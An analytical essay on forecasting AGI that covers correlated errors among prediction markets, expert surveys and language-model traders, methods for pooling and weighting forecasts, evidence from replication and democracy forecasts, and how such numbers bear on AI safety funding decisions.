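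Automated traders can also make forecasts duplicate each other. Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold all allow them, and many of these traders may rely on the same few language models. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran markets in which ten copies of a small language model bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The market chose correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone. Using 40 copies didn't help, because the copies tended to fail on the same questions.

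Much of the similarity came from a training step that teaches models to give the kind of answer people prefer. Mistakes were less similar between models from different developers, but still far from independent. The questions were about common misconceptions, which may have exaggerated the effect. Nobody has reported what share of the bets on AGI comes from such programs.

Human forecasters might also copy language models. Spiro (2026) looked for this in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the forecasts language models would have given, but no more than expected from forecasters learning the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out some copying.

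### How few traders set a price

On large exchanges, a small share of traders seems to produce most of the accuracy. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram summarizes a study of 1.7 million Polymarket accounts that traded $13.7 billion between 2023 and 2025. About 3% of the accounts made persistent profits, and their trades accounted for most of the movement in prices towards the eventual outcome. The other accounts produced most of the trading volume but didn't make prices more accurate, and their losses paid for the skilled traders' profits.

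These are accounts, and one person may use several, as Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe point out. Skill was also only moderately stable. In *Wisdom of a Few?*, LeCompte reports that 44% of the traders classified as skilled were still skilled in data not used to classify them.

If 3% of traders are skilled and they choose markets at random, a market with ten traders has a 74% chance of having no skilled ones. With 48 traders, the number in one of the Millennium Prize markets, the chance is still 23%. Real traders don't choose at random. Skilled traders probably trade in more markets than others do, which would make these figures too pessimistic. But they also have the most to lose by tying up their stakes until 2030.

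Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2016) found in *Crowd Prediction Systems* that small, select crowds were the most accurate. But the researchers could choose forecasters by their track records, whereas anyone who finds a Manifold market can bet in it.

Kalshi's election markets show how a market can work despite unrepresentative traders. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses anonymized records of Kalshi trading in the month before the 2024 US election. The traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. Those who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. But those who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to how their home areas voted.

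Crane and Strumpf also found that Kalshi's prices were more accurate than forecasts based on polls. This finding is weaker than the evidence about who placed which bets, because it depends on the result. Donald Trump won, so whoever had rated his chances highest looked most accurate, and the swing states all went the same way.

The advantage disappeared in small markets. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House districts six days before the election and attracted less than $250,000 in total. The contracts had a Brier score of 0.241, worse than the 0.192 of FiveThirtyEight's statistical model. On PredictIt in 2016, where nobody could put more than $850 into a contract, registered Republicans placed 58% of their shares on Trump, compared with 36% for registered Democrats. Without large, profit-seeking traders, the price depends more on who is betting.

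Crane and Strumpf model the bias in a price as how unrepresentative the traders are multiplied by how much a trader's background affects their beliefs, so there is no bias if either factor is zero. Neither is likely to be zero for AGI. People who follow AI closely enough to bet on it are unusual, and the early dates from the AI Digest survey suggest that their beliefs about AGI are unusual too.

### People, information and models of progress

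When two crowds share members, their average errors are correlated because the shared members' errors count in both. If each crowd has 50 people, 15 people belong to both, and each person's error is independent of everyone else's, the errors of the two averages have a correlation of 15/50, or 0.3. Removing the duplicates would eliminate this correlation.

Shared information is a bigger problem, because crowds with no members in common still read the same news. Spiro cites earlier research in which the correlation between two people's errors was typically 0.1 to 0.3. Suppose it is 0.2 for any two people, whether or not they belong to the same crowd. The averages of two separate crowds of 50 then have a correlation of

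50 × 0.2 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) = 0.93.

Averaging forecasts cancels out most individual mistakes but leaves the shared ones. So even if Manifold's traders and LEAP's panelists were entirely different people, their agreement might still be weak confirmation of their forecasts. Real crowds this different probably have less in common than this example assumes.

People can also have different information and still make the same mistake in interpreting it. If traders, panelists and researchers all expect AI to keep improving at its old pace, they will all predict its advances too late when it speeds up, as they mostly did on mathematics. Markets don't automatically correct this kind of mistake, and it can last if few informed traders bet against it. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) examines the tendency of Manifold's traders to overestimate how often people achieve their own goals.

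It is hard to tell whether traders and surveyed experts make the same errors because they share information or because they share a model of progress. If both groups react to one misleading benchmark result, correcting it should reverse the shift in their forecasts. A shared model is the more likely cause if they keep missing in the same direction on different milestones despite new evidence. Asking forecasters for their reasoning, as LEAP does, would help distinguish these causes.

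### The effective number of sources

Suppose n sources are equally accurate on average, and the average correlation between the errors of any two is r. If the variance of each source's error is v, the variance of the error in their simple average is

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With independent sources it would be v/n. The average of the n sources is therefore as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

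independent ones. Five sources with r = 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5.

| Number of sources | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The effective number of sources can't exceed 1/r, however many there are. A funder who already has five sources with r = 0.6 would gain very little from a sixth of the same kind. A source that made different mistakes would help more, even if it were somewhat less accurate. Begin and colleagues tested ten copies of a language model with r = 0.70, which by this formula counted as 1.4 forecasters.

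Nobody has measured r for Manifold, Metaculus and the expert panels on AI questions, so 0.6 is only an illustration.

### Estimating r from resolved questions

To estimate r, a researcher would collect questions that several sources answered at about the same time, and wait for them to resolve. For each source and question, the error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). For each pair of sources, r is the correlation between their errors across all the questions. Spiro did this for three language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The average correlation was 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones.

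Calculated this way, r includes luck as well as shared mistakes. If every event in a set has a 30% chance of happening, forecasters might typically miss that figure by ten percentage points, each in a random direction independent of the others. They would share no mistakes, but their errors would have a correlation of about 0.95, because all their forecasts would look far too low when an event happened and somewhat too high when it didn't. The formula would count five of these forecasters as one, although averaging their forecasts would more than halve their typical distance from 30%.

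Spiro's 0.77 correlation must also come partly from luck. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, while the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. If the crowd did as well as anyone could have, and the models' mistakes were unrelated, luck alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5. The excess over 0.5 suggests that the models did share mistakes. Applying the formula to markets and surveys would first require the same adjustment.

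A bigger obstacle is the lack of suitable questions. Calibration City's 931 linked markets could help estimate r between platforms, but they don't include expert surveys, and most aren't about AI. AI Impacts' questions are mostly about when things will happen, often decades ahead. LEAP began only recently, and many of its questions run to 2030 or 2040. Even when a panel and a market cover the same milestone, they often define it differently, and a difference in forecasts caused by wording would look like independence.

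With ten unrelated questions and a measured r of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89, so five sources could be fully independent or little better than one. A hundred unrelated questions would narrow the interval to between 0.46 and 0.71, or 1.3 to 1.8 effective sources. But questions about AI are related to each other. *ForecastBench* (2024), which compares the forecasting ability of AI models, treats its questions as independent and acknowledges that this could overstate its certainty if accuracy is correlated within a topic. Its questions cover many subjects, and the problem would be much worse for a set drawn only from AI.

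### When a copy is still useful

A market can be accurate because it copies an accurate forecast. Before the 2022 US midterms, one successful Manifold trader deliberately moved the site's prices closer to FiveThirtyEight's forecasts. Manifold's good result that year is therefore weak evidence that its users understood elections, but better evidence that they knew whom to trust. A market that identifies reliable forecasters is useful to someone who doesn't know a field, since it can be hard to tell which of several confident experts has the best record.

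Traders can also update a forecast that its authors have left unchanged. While AI Impacts' 2024 survey was still unpublished, a trader could have started from the previous survey's dates and moved them earlier when AI achieved a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad. The resulting price would depend heavily on the previous survey but be more useful. A funder should then use the price in place of the old survey result, rather than count the two as separate evidence.

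Both benefits depend on traders choosing well, and a trader who copies the wrong forecast of AGI may not find out until 2030.

Researchers could check whether Manifold adds anything to Metaculus's forecast by seeing which moves first. The traders are probably contributing something if Manifold's price tends to move first and Metaculus follows, but they are probably copying if the price follows a few days later. Manifold makes the time of every bet available for such a test. *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026) uses these records to study how traders affect each other in 76 resolved markets, each with at least 30 traders and between 50 and 2,591 bets. The market on AGI by 2030 has only ten traders and probably too few bets for the test to show anything.

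## Combining market prices with expert surveys

A researcher with both a market price and a survey result for an AI milestone can combine them in four steps: match the definitions and deadlines, correct each number for known bias, average the two in log odds with more weight on the more accurate source, and widen the range around the result to account for guesses made in the earlier steps. This section uses the example of the ten-trader Manifold market on AGI by 2030, which stood at 50% in May 2026.

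### Matching definitions and deadlines

The Information reported that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year. Averaging those odds with a price for AGI arriving by 2030 wouldn't give the probability of either event.

Deadlines are the easier part to fix. If the chance of an event stays the same from month to month, a probability p over t months becomes

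1 − (1 − p)^(u/t)

over u months. In April 2026 Manifold's yearly series gave 29% for AGI before 2029, about 33 months away. Moving the deadline to 2030 raises that to about 37%. The series itself had shown a similar gap between those two deadlines a year earlier. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), from a group that surveys political scientists about US democracy, uses the same assumption to check whether falling forecasts reflect a change of mind or just the shrinking time left.

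The LEAP panel's answers in spring 2026 implied about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The same formula, which assumes a constant yearly chance, converts that to about 6% by 2030. That figure is too high if the yearly chance rises as AI improves.

No formula converts a probability under one definition of AGI into a probability under another. LEAP's definition is stricter than the Manifold market's, so a panel asked the market's question would presumably give more than 6%. That question doesn't seem to have appeared in any survey, so the examples below use 20% for the survey, purely for illustration.

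### Two corrections that pull in opposite directions

The general record of prediction markets suggests that low prices are too high when resolution is far off, but AI milestones have recently arrived sooner than people forecast, which suggests that low prices on AI questions are too low. The record we rely on therefore determines whether we should lower or raise Manifold's May 2026 price of 15% for AGI before 2028.

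Adjusting a 15% price by Kalshi's average calibration slope for contracts with more than a month to run, 1.32, gives a probability of 9%. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found that users of Metaculus and of PredictionBook, a site for recording predictions, also overestimated the chance of YES, apparently by more for questions that resolved further in the future. Users don't stake money on either site, so waiting for a payout can't be the only reason that long-range forecasts run high.

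Experts in the 2022 persuasion tournament gave odds on four AI results, all of which AI went on to achieve. Doubling those odds would have brought all four forecasts closer to what happened, and any larger factor would have brought them closer still. The data therefore support an upward correction but don't show how large it should be, so the doubling in this table is only an example.

| Correction | A price of 15% becomes | A price of 50% becomes |
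|---|---|---|
| Slope of 1.32 (Kalshi average, over a month left) | 9% | 50% |
| Slope of 1.73 (Kalshi politics, over a month left) | 5% | 50% |
| Odds doubled (AI milestones come early) | 26% | 67% |
| Slope of 1.32, then odds doubled | 17% | 67% |

Applying both corrections to the 15% price gives a result close to 15%. Applying only one gives 9% or 26%, depending on which is used, and there is evidence for either.

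The case for using the slope is that its main cause, the cost of waiting, should affect any long-dated market. But its size varies by subject. Le also fitted curves without assuming a constant slope, and found that a price of 75 cents corresponded to a probability of about 89% in political markets and 69% in weather markets. Even within politics, slopes at individual horizons ranged from 0.54 for contracts on the Trump administration to 4.02 for contracts on governors. Nobody has estimated a slope for AI markets, play-money markets or waits of several years.

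The upward correction has a different weakness, which is that it comes from forecasts people made before they knew how fast AI would improve. If today's traders have already raised their estimates in response to that progress, doubling the odds corrects for the same surprise twice. The surprises were also mostly about mathematics and benchmarks, while early prices on AGI itself have tended to be too high. For example, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, with 302 traders, fell from 17% in April 2025 to 5%.

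Neither correction is justified at full strength. A mild slope seems reasonable for a low price because the mechanism is well understood. A slope of 1.15, about half of Kalshi's average correction, would turn 15% into 12%. It would leave a price of 50% unchanged. The AI record is a better reason to widen the range than to apply a fixed upward shift.

### Averaging probabilities or log odds

The simplest way to combine two forecasts is linear pooling, which averages the probabilities. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains the main alternative, logarithmic pooling, which averages the log odds. This is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. With the market at 50% and the survey at 20%, linear pooling gives 35%. The corresponding odds are 1 and 0.25, and their geometric mean is 0.5, so logarithmic pooling gives 33%.

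The two methods differ much more for unlikely events. If one source puts a catastrophe at 20% and another at 0.2%, linear pooling gives 10.1% and logarithmic pooling gives 2.2%. If the second estimate is 0.02% instead, the linear result barely changes, but the logarithmic one drops to 0.7%.

For a market with one answer per year, the same method can pool all the answers at once by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities for each year, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. In the book's example, pooling forecasts of 60%, 36% and 4% for three outcomes with forecasts of 75%, 5% and 20% gives 75%, 15% and 10%.

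*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each rule gives the correct answer. Linear pooling is correct when the forecasts describe alternative cases and only one of them applies, so it suits uncertainty about definitions. For example, there might be a 60% chance that a market's creator will read the criteria loosely and a 40% chance of a strict reading. If YES is 40% likely under the loose reading and 10% likely under the strict one, its overall probability is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10%, or 28%.

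Averaging log odds is correct when the forecasts repeat the same evidence, or when they all exaggerate or understate their log odds by a common factor that happens to cancel out. When two forecasters start from the same probability and then see separate evidence, one should instead multiply their odds and divide once by the starting odds, which can give a very different answer.

| Rule for pooling 50% and 20% | Result |
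|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 35% |
| Average the log odds | 33% |
| Multiply the odds, if both sources started from 50% | 20% |
| Multiply the odds, if both sources started from 10% | 69% |

The last result is higher than both inputs because it treats the survey and the market as separate evidence. If everyone started from 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the survey's respondents saw evidence that raised the odds by a factor of 2.25, and the traders saw evidence that raised them by a factor of 9. If that evidence were separate, it would be right to multiply the starting odds by both factors. For AGI it almost certainly isn't, because traders and researchers share so much of their information, so averaging log odds is the safer default.

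### When to push the result away from 50%

Extremizing means moving a pooled forecast further from 50%, usually by multiplying its log odds by a number above 1. It improved the polls in the Good Judgment Project, where the researchers doubled the log odds.

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) explains why moving an average forecast further from 50% can work. In one of its models, forecasters start with no idea how often something succeeds and update after seeing some trials. A forecaster who sees two successes in two trials gives the next one a 75% chance. If a second forecaster sees two successes in two other trials, their average is also 75%, but someone who knew about all four would say 83%. The average is lower because each forecaster has allowed for initial ignorance, and averaging counts that allowance twice.

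If both forecasters watched the same two trials, 75% is already right. Shared information can even reverse the correction needed. Suppose both see the same two successes, and each privately sees a different failure. Each forecasts 60%. The combined evidence is two successes and two failures, which supports 50%, so extremizing would make the forecast worse.

*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) compares a pooled forecast with the forecast of someone who has all the forecasters' information. In its model, the pooled forecast is too close to 50% more than half the time if some forecasters know more than others, and exactly half the time if they all know the same amount.

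Lichtendahl and colleagues also argue that a forecast should be moved away from the starting probability, which may not be 50%. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is bolder than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%. For AGI, multiplying the log odds of the pooled 33% forecast by 1.5 lowers it to 26%. But if 10% was a reasonable starting point, moving the forecast 1.5 times as far from it in log odds raises it to 51%. A researcher who doesn't know the starting point, or whether the market and the survey had separate information, should leave the pooled figure unadjusted.

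### How much weight the market gets

Equal weights make sense for two equally accurate sources, and simple averages are often hard to beat. But a price set by ten people is probably noisier than a good survey. Let s1 be the market's typical error in log odds, s2 the survey's, and r the correlation between their errors. If the market gets weight w and the survey gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

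w² s1² + (1 − w)² s2² + 2w(1 − w) r s1 s2.

This is smallest when

w = (s2² − r s1 s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2 r s1 s2).

The formula assumes that each source's errors average out to zero, so the correction for bias comes first. Each error is the difference between a source's estimate and the best available probability, rather than the outcome, so it excludes luck in how the event turns out.

Suppose the typical error is 1.2 for the market and 0.8 for the survey. The right figure could then easily be anywhere from 23% to 77% if the market price is 50%, and from about 10% to 36% if the survey result is 20%.

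| Correlation of errors | Market's weight | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 26% | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 7% | 0.80 |

The survey alone has an error of 0.80. With a correlation of 0.6, adding the market barely reduces that error, and giving it equal weight would raise the error to 0.90. Above a correlation of 0.67 (s2 divided by s1), the market's weight turns negative because the price is then best seen as a noisy copy of the survey. Nobody knows the correlation well enough to justify a negative weight, so zero is a sensible minimum.

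The weights reverse if the market is the better source. For example, if a busy market has an error of 0.8 and an out-of-date survey has an error of 1.2, the market gets 74% of the weight when the correlation between their errors is 0.2 and 93% when it is 0.6. In the Good Judgment Project's randomized comparison, the market beat the simple average of the polls, so surveys don't necessarily have the smaller error.

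### A pooled probability for AGI by 2030

The market's 50% has log odds of 0 and the survey's 20% has log odds of −1.39. With a weight of 26% on the market, the pooled log odds are 0.74 × −1.39, or −1.02, which is a probability of about 27%. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| Market 50%, survey 20%, correlation 0.2 | 27% |
| Correlation 0.6 | 22% |
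| Equal weights | 33% |
| Market more accurate than the survey (errors of 0.8 and 1.2) | 41% |
| Market 37%, from the yearly series | 24% |
| Survey 6%, from LEAP's stricter definition | 12% |
| Survey 50%, like the AI Digest respondents | 50% |
| Odds doubled after pooling | 42% |

The choice of survey affects the result far more than the correlation between the survey's errors and the market's. Switching from LEAP's panel to AI Digest's readers raises the result from 12% to 50%, while tripling the correlation lowers it by 5 points. Finding a survey with the right question is therefore a better use of time than refining the weight given to a ten-trader market.

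The range has to cover both the combined error of 0.72 and the imperfect match between the questions. If the mismatch adds an independent error of 0.5, the total is √(0.72² + 0.5²), or 0.88. One such error on either side of −1.02 gives a range of 13% to 46%, which should contain the right figure about two-thirds of the time. Two errors give 6% to 68%. Averaging over the whole range gives about 29%, so the best single estimate hardly changes from 27%.

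### Small markets and surveys on scientific replication

Few studies have directly tested combining a market with a survey, but scientists have run the two side by side to predict whether repeat experiments would confirm published findings. Dreber and colleagues did this for psychology, Camerer and colleagues for economics and later for social science papers in *Science* and *Nature*, and Forsell and colleagues for Many Labs 2, a second psychology project. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the results.

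In each project, researchers stated the probability that each finding would replicate, then traded on the outcome for about two weeks. An automated market maker using Hanson's rule set the prices, and traders could exchange the tokens they won for money. The markets were small, with 26 to 193 trades each. Gordon and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if it gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%.

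| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average price | Market correct | Survey correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 40 | 38% | 56% | 70% | 58% |
| Economics | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% |
| *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% | 66% |

The overall difference between 73% and 66% could easily be due to chance. The market's average distance from the outcome was significantly smaller, 0.384 against the survey's 0.423, but that measure favors extreme forecasts. Someone who believes the chance is 60% minimizes the expected distance by saying 100%, and the market's prices were further from 50% than the survey's averages. When Gordon and colleagues replaced each survey answer with a yes or no vote and used the share of yes votes as the forecast, the survey's average distance fell to 0.39, almost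 the same as the market's.

The published results don't include a test of the two combined, but the averages, spreads and correlations are enough to estimate how one would have turned out. The Brier score is roughly 0.19 for the market and a little over 0.20 for the survey, and a simple average of the two forecasts scores in between. In hindsight, the best weighting would have used only the market. Averaging didn't improve on the market because the same people produced both sets of forecasts, which had a correlation of 0.85, and because both were too optimistic by more than ten points. Lowering every price by 14 points would have improved the market's score to about 0.17, though nobody could have known the right amount beforehand.

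Averaging market prices with traders' stated beliefs helped in the Good Judgment Project, probably because the researchers weighted those beliefs by track record, which added information the price didn't contain.

Later projects also found little difference between markets and surveys. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, prices and survey beliefs on 41 claims had a correlation of 0.90. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* reports an accuracy of 0.61 for both, on a scale where 1 is perfect. That market's opening prices, calculated from each claim's p-value (a standard measure of statistical evidence), scored 0.64. Two weeks of expert trading may not have improved accuracy, although the margins of error overlap.

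The original p-value, which forecasters can see, may explain much of their success in predicting which findings replicate. In Gordon and colleagues' data, 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* describes a project on new hypotheses, which had no earlier p-values. Its 39 participants showed little ability to predict the 22 results, by market or by survey. Forecasting AGI is more like that project, since forecasters have no results from earlier attempts to guide them.

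### Markets and experts on democratic decline

Markets and experts have seemed to disagree about the future of US democracy. In October 2025, *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* (2025) listed nine forecasts from Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket beside warnings from scholars and commentators. The following March, *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* (2026) reported that the median forecast on the same nine questions had moved only 3 points in five months, while experts' ratings of US democracy had fallen 14 points on a 100-point scale. The post blamed this difference on the cost of tying up money for years and concluded that experts should get more weight than markets on long-range questions.

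Commenters on the March post pointed out that a change in a rating can't be compared with a change in a probability, and that Metaculus forecasters don't tie up money. They also noticed that the post got the direction of the bias wrong. If having to wait for a market to resolve pulls prices towards 50%, a 3% price for a civil war overstates the danger, but the post claimed that markets understate it.

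The dates are an even bigger problem. According to Bright Line Watch, the 14-point fall happened between November 2024 and April 2025, months before the first set of prices. Between September 2025 and early March 2026, its experts' average rating rose from 54 to 57, and by July it was 60. Forecasters on Metaculus became less worried too. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* describes an index built from questions about specific threats. The index's expected level for 2027–2028 fell from 47% in late 2025 to 39%. Prices that rose sharply in those months would have moved away from the experts' views.

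Some starting prices also differ between the two posts. For October 8, 2025, the March post gives 26% for a Manifold market on the "end of democracy as we know it" and 69% for one on whether the US would still be a liberal democracy. The October post had listed 48% and 61% for the same day. If the October post's figures are used throughout, the median movement is 5 points. The two markets also contradicted each other by March, when the first had fallen to 23%, which is reassuring, and the second to 40%, which is alarming. According to the March post, a suggested change to one market's criteria lowered its price by 18 points.

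The case for the markets is also weak. A former top-ranked Manifold trader commented on the October post that the listed markets were "very biased", that their criteria were extremely subjective, and that opportunity cost kept their low prices from falling to the right level.

Expert surveys have a measurable bias too. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little checked political scientists' forecasts of 69 bad events for Bright Line Watch, with an average of 254 forecasts per event. The experts overestimated the risk, giving the events an average probability of 45% when 22% of them happened. But they were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50%, one happened, while 13 of the 16 events above 75% did.

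A correction can fix this kind of error. Adjusting the experts' median forecasts for pessimism lowered their average squared error from 0.17 to 0.10. The adjustment would probably help less on new events, because Little appears to have fitted and scored it on the same ones. It turns a median of 50% into 14%. If a market priced the same event at 15%, averaging the raw numbers in log odds would give about 30%, while correcting the experts first would give between 14% and 15%. The experts' known bias would then explain almost all of their apparent disagreement with the market.

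In July 2026 Bright Line Watch asked its experts six questions using Metaculus's exact wording. The adjusted expert forecast put the chance that two or more losing candidates in competitive Senate or governor's races would refuse to concede at 14%, and Metaculus put it at 17%. Metaculus gave a 45% chance that the president or another official would direct law enforcement not to enforce a court order in 2027–2028, while the adjusted experts and three AI forecasting systems gave between 11% and 24%. The crowd was more worried than the experts on this second question, contrary to the story of complacent markets and alarmed experts.

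Even identical wording doesn't guarantee that forecasters are answering the same question. Metaculus's crowd gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post by the end of 2026, although a former vice admiral had already filed in January to run for Congress. Two of the AI systems had found the filing and gave at least 99%. Across the questions for 2025–2026, the correlation between Metaculus and the median AI forecast was only 0.30, partly because of such disagreements about whether past events counted. For 2027–2028, when no qualifying event could have happened yet, it was 0.88.

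## Using the combined numbers in research and funding decisions

A forecast is useful for a decision only if some realistic change in it would lead to a different choice. Suppose a funder can pay for one of two AI safety programs. Program A prepares for early AGI, and yields 10 units of benefit if AGI arrives by 2030 and 2 if it doesn't. Program B trains researchers whose work takes years to pay off, and yields 4 units if AGI arrives by 2030 and 6 if it doesn't. If p is the chance of AGI by 2030, the expected benefits are

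A: 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

B: 4p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 2p

The two grants have equal average yields when p is 40%. Above that the funder should choose A, and below it B. At the pooled estimate of 27%, A yields 4.2 units on average and B yields 5.5, so B is the better grant. B is also better at 10% or 35%, so two advisers who disagree about those figures don't need to resolve their disagreement before the funder chooses B.

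### When a change in price should change a grant

Suppose the market price rises from 20% to 25%. Even if the funder believed the price completely, B's lead would only shrink from 2 units to 1.5. If the funder gives the market a weight of 26% and the survey stays at 20%, the pooled forecast rises to about 21%. In a pool of Ṁ100, like the one behind the ten-trader market, a single bet of about Ṁ8 could raise the price from 20% to 25%.

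The price at which the funder should switch to A depends heavily on the market's weight. This table keeps the survey at 20%.

| Weight on the market | Price at which the pooled forecast reaches 40% |
|---|---|
| 7% | Above 99.9% |
| 26% | 92% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 74% | 48% |

Because the market has a weight of only 26%, almost no movement in it should change the grant. Someone could also push the ten-trader market from 50% to 92% for about Ṁ240, so a funder who sees it at 92% should find out who bet, and why, before moving any money.

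A rise from 20% to 25% can matter if the market is busy enough to trust and the switching point lies in between, say at 22%. But the two programs are almost equally good near that point. If the gap between them changed at the same rate as in the example, A would lead by only 0.3 units at 25%. That lead could decide a new grant, but it would hardly justify canceling an existing one.

Small changes in the forecast also matter a little to a funder who splits a budget. If each doubling of a program's money adds the same amount of benefit, the best split is proportional to the programs' expected benefits. Program A should get 39% of the budget at p = 20% and 42% at p = 25%. A funder who takes the market price at face value would therefore shift about $300,000 of a $10 million budget. If the pooled forecast rises only from 20% to 21%, the shift is about $75,000.

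The benefits are guesses too. If program A would yield 8 units after early AGI instead of 10, the switching point rises from 40% to 50%, which is more than most news about the market would justify changing the probability estimate. A funder who has spent a week on the probability and an hour on what the programs would achieve should probably have spent more of that time on the programs.

Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy, has applied a similar test to the forecasting projects it pays for. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting asks for forecasts that can guide action. It notes that a candidate's chance of winning an election could rise from 45% to 60% without clear implications for most people's policies.

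### What a better forecast would be worth

Given the range around the pooled 27%, there is about a one-in-four chance that the best available probability is above 40%, in which case the funder should have chosen A. Knowing that probability exactly would raise the expected benefit by about 0.3 units, or a little under 6% of what B yields. For a $1 million grant, that knowledge would therefore be worth at most about $56,000.

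This is the value of information, the average improvement in the decision from knowing more. A price from the ten-trader market is worth much less than $56,000, because the funder would choose B at almost any price the market could show. The $56,000 figure would be larger if the programs' results depended more on when AGI arrives, and zero if one program were better at every date.

### Uses that suit thin markets

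A sudden move in a thin market is worth a few minutes spent looking for news, even though most such moves will turn out to mean nothing. The trader who kept buying in the 2023 market on the extinction statement had a reason, and a reader could have asked about it without trusting the price.

Thin markets can also expose vague definitions, since traders look for loopholes that might lose them a bet. The arguments in the comments are often more useful to a researcher than the price. *AI and Its Consequences*, a set of dated predictions about AI, took many of its questions from Manifold and changed the wording of some. Markets on what will happen in the next few months are also useful, because their prices can soon be checked against results.

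An organization shouldn't plan its hiring around a date taken from a thinly traded market, because the price may mostly reflect the 50% at which the market opened. Such a price is even less suitable as a probability of extinction. Nobody can collect on a YES, a few rich users can hold the price where they like, and the decision may depend on whether the risk is 1% or 3%, a difference too small for these markets to measure.

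Busier markets do better on nearer risks. In a 2026 Asterisk essay, the head of the AI forecasting company FutureSearch sorted thousands of Kalshi and Polymarket contracts by how readers might use them. The essay found that what traders supply best matches what readers want in risk monitoring, such as markets on whether one country will strike another this week. The 2,821 risk-monitoring contracts had a median trading volume of $82,000. Even these tend to follow a danger already in the news, since a story has to be big before it attracts enough traders. In late 2021, a thinly traded Kalshi market put the chance that German Covid cases would pass a certain level at 3%. A week later Omicron hit, and the market resolved YES.

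The essay rates markets on AI much lower. It counted dozens of them, with $25 million in trading, mostly on which company would have the top model on a given date, and judged them too poor to help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation. It also found that more trading went with better accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days. That is a reason to worry more about thin trading in a market on 2030 than in one on next month, though even the long markets in the sample were far shorter than an AGI market. The author has an interest in this conclusion, because the essay ends by predicting that people will ask AI systems for forecasts instead.

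### How funders and researchers have used forecasts

Public examples of AI safety funders acting on a market price are scarce. One of the clearest uses of a price by someone in the field concerns nuclear war. In the comments on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (Abramovitch, 2026), Oliver Habryka said he consults prediction markets every week, including markets on Anthropic's safety policies. When asked for a decision they had changed, he said he had used markets on nuclear war to set a threshold for evacuating Lighthaven, a conference venue he helps run, and to decide on emergency supplies.

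This is a sensible use of a market price. Leaving a building is a small inconvenience compared with staying during a nuclear attack, so even a rough number can justify leaving, and the price can change within hours. Another commenter pointed out that these markets, like those on extinction, probably understate the danger, so the market price that prompts someone to leave should be lower than the probability at which they would want to leave.

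Forecasts from other sources have had more visible effects on funding. Rosenberg (2026) writes in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that the 2022 persuasion tournament helped inspire a call by Coefficient Giving for better AI benchmarks. The forecasters expected most existing benchmarks to reach their ceiling within a few years, and they disagreed about AI's impact for reasons that progress on those benchmarks wouldn't settle. The tournament was therefore useful because it revealed a gap in what researchers were measuring. Rosenberg runs the Forecasting Research Institute, which organized the tournament.

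Coefficient Giving has its grantmakers predict how their own grants will turn out, so they can check their judgment later. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, collected forecasts of US health aid for 2025 to 2027. AI companies have hired forecasters too, but *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* criticizes the published numbers for lacking the reasoning that would let others learn from them.

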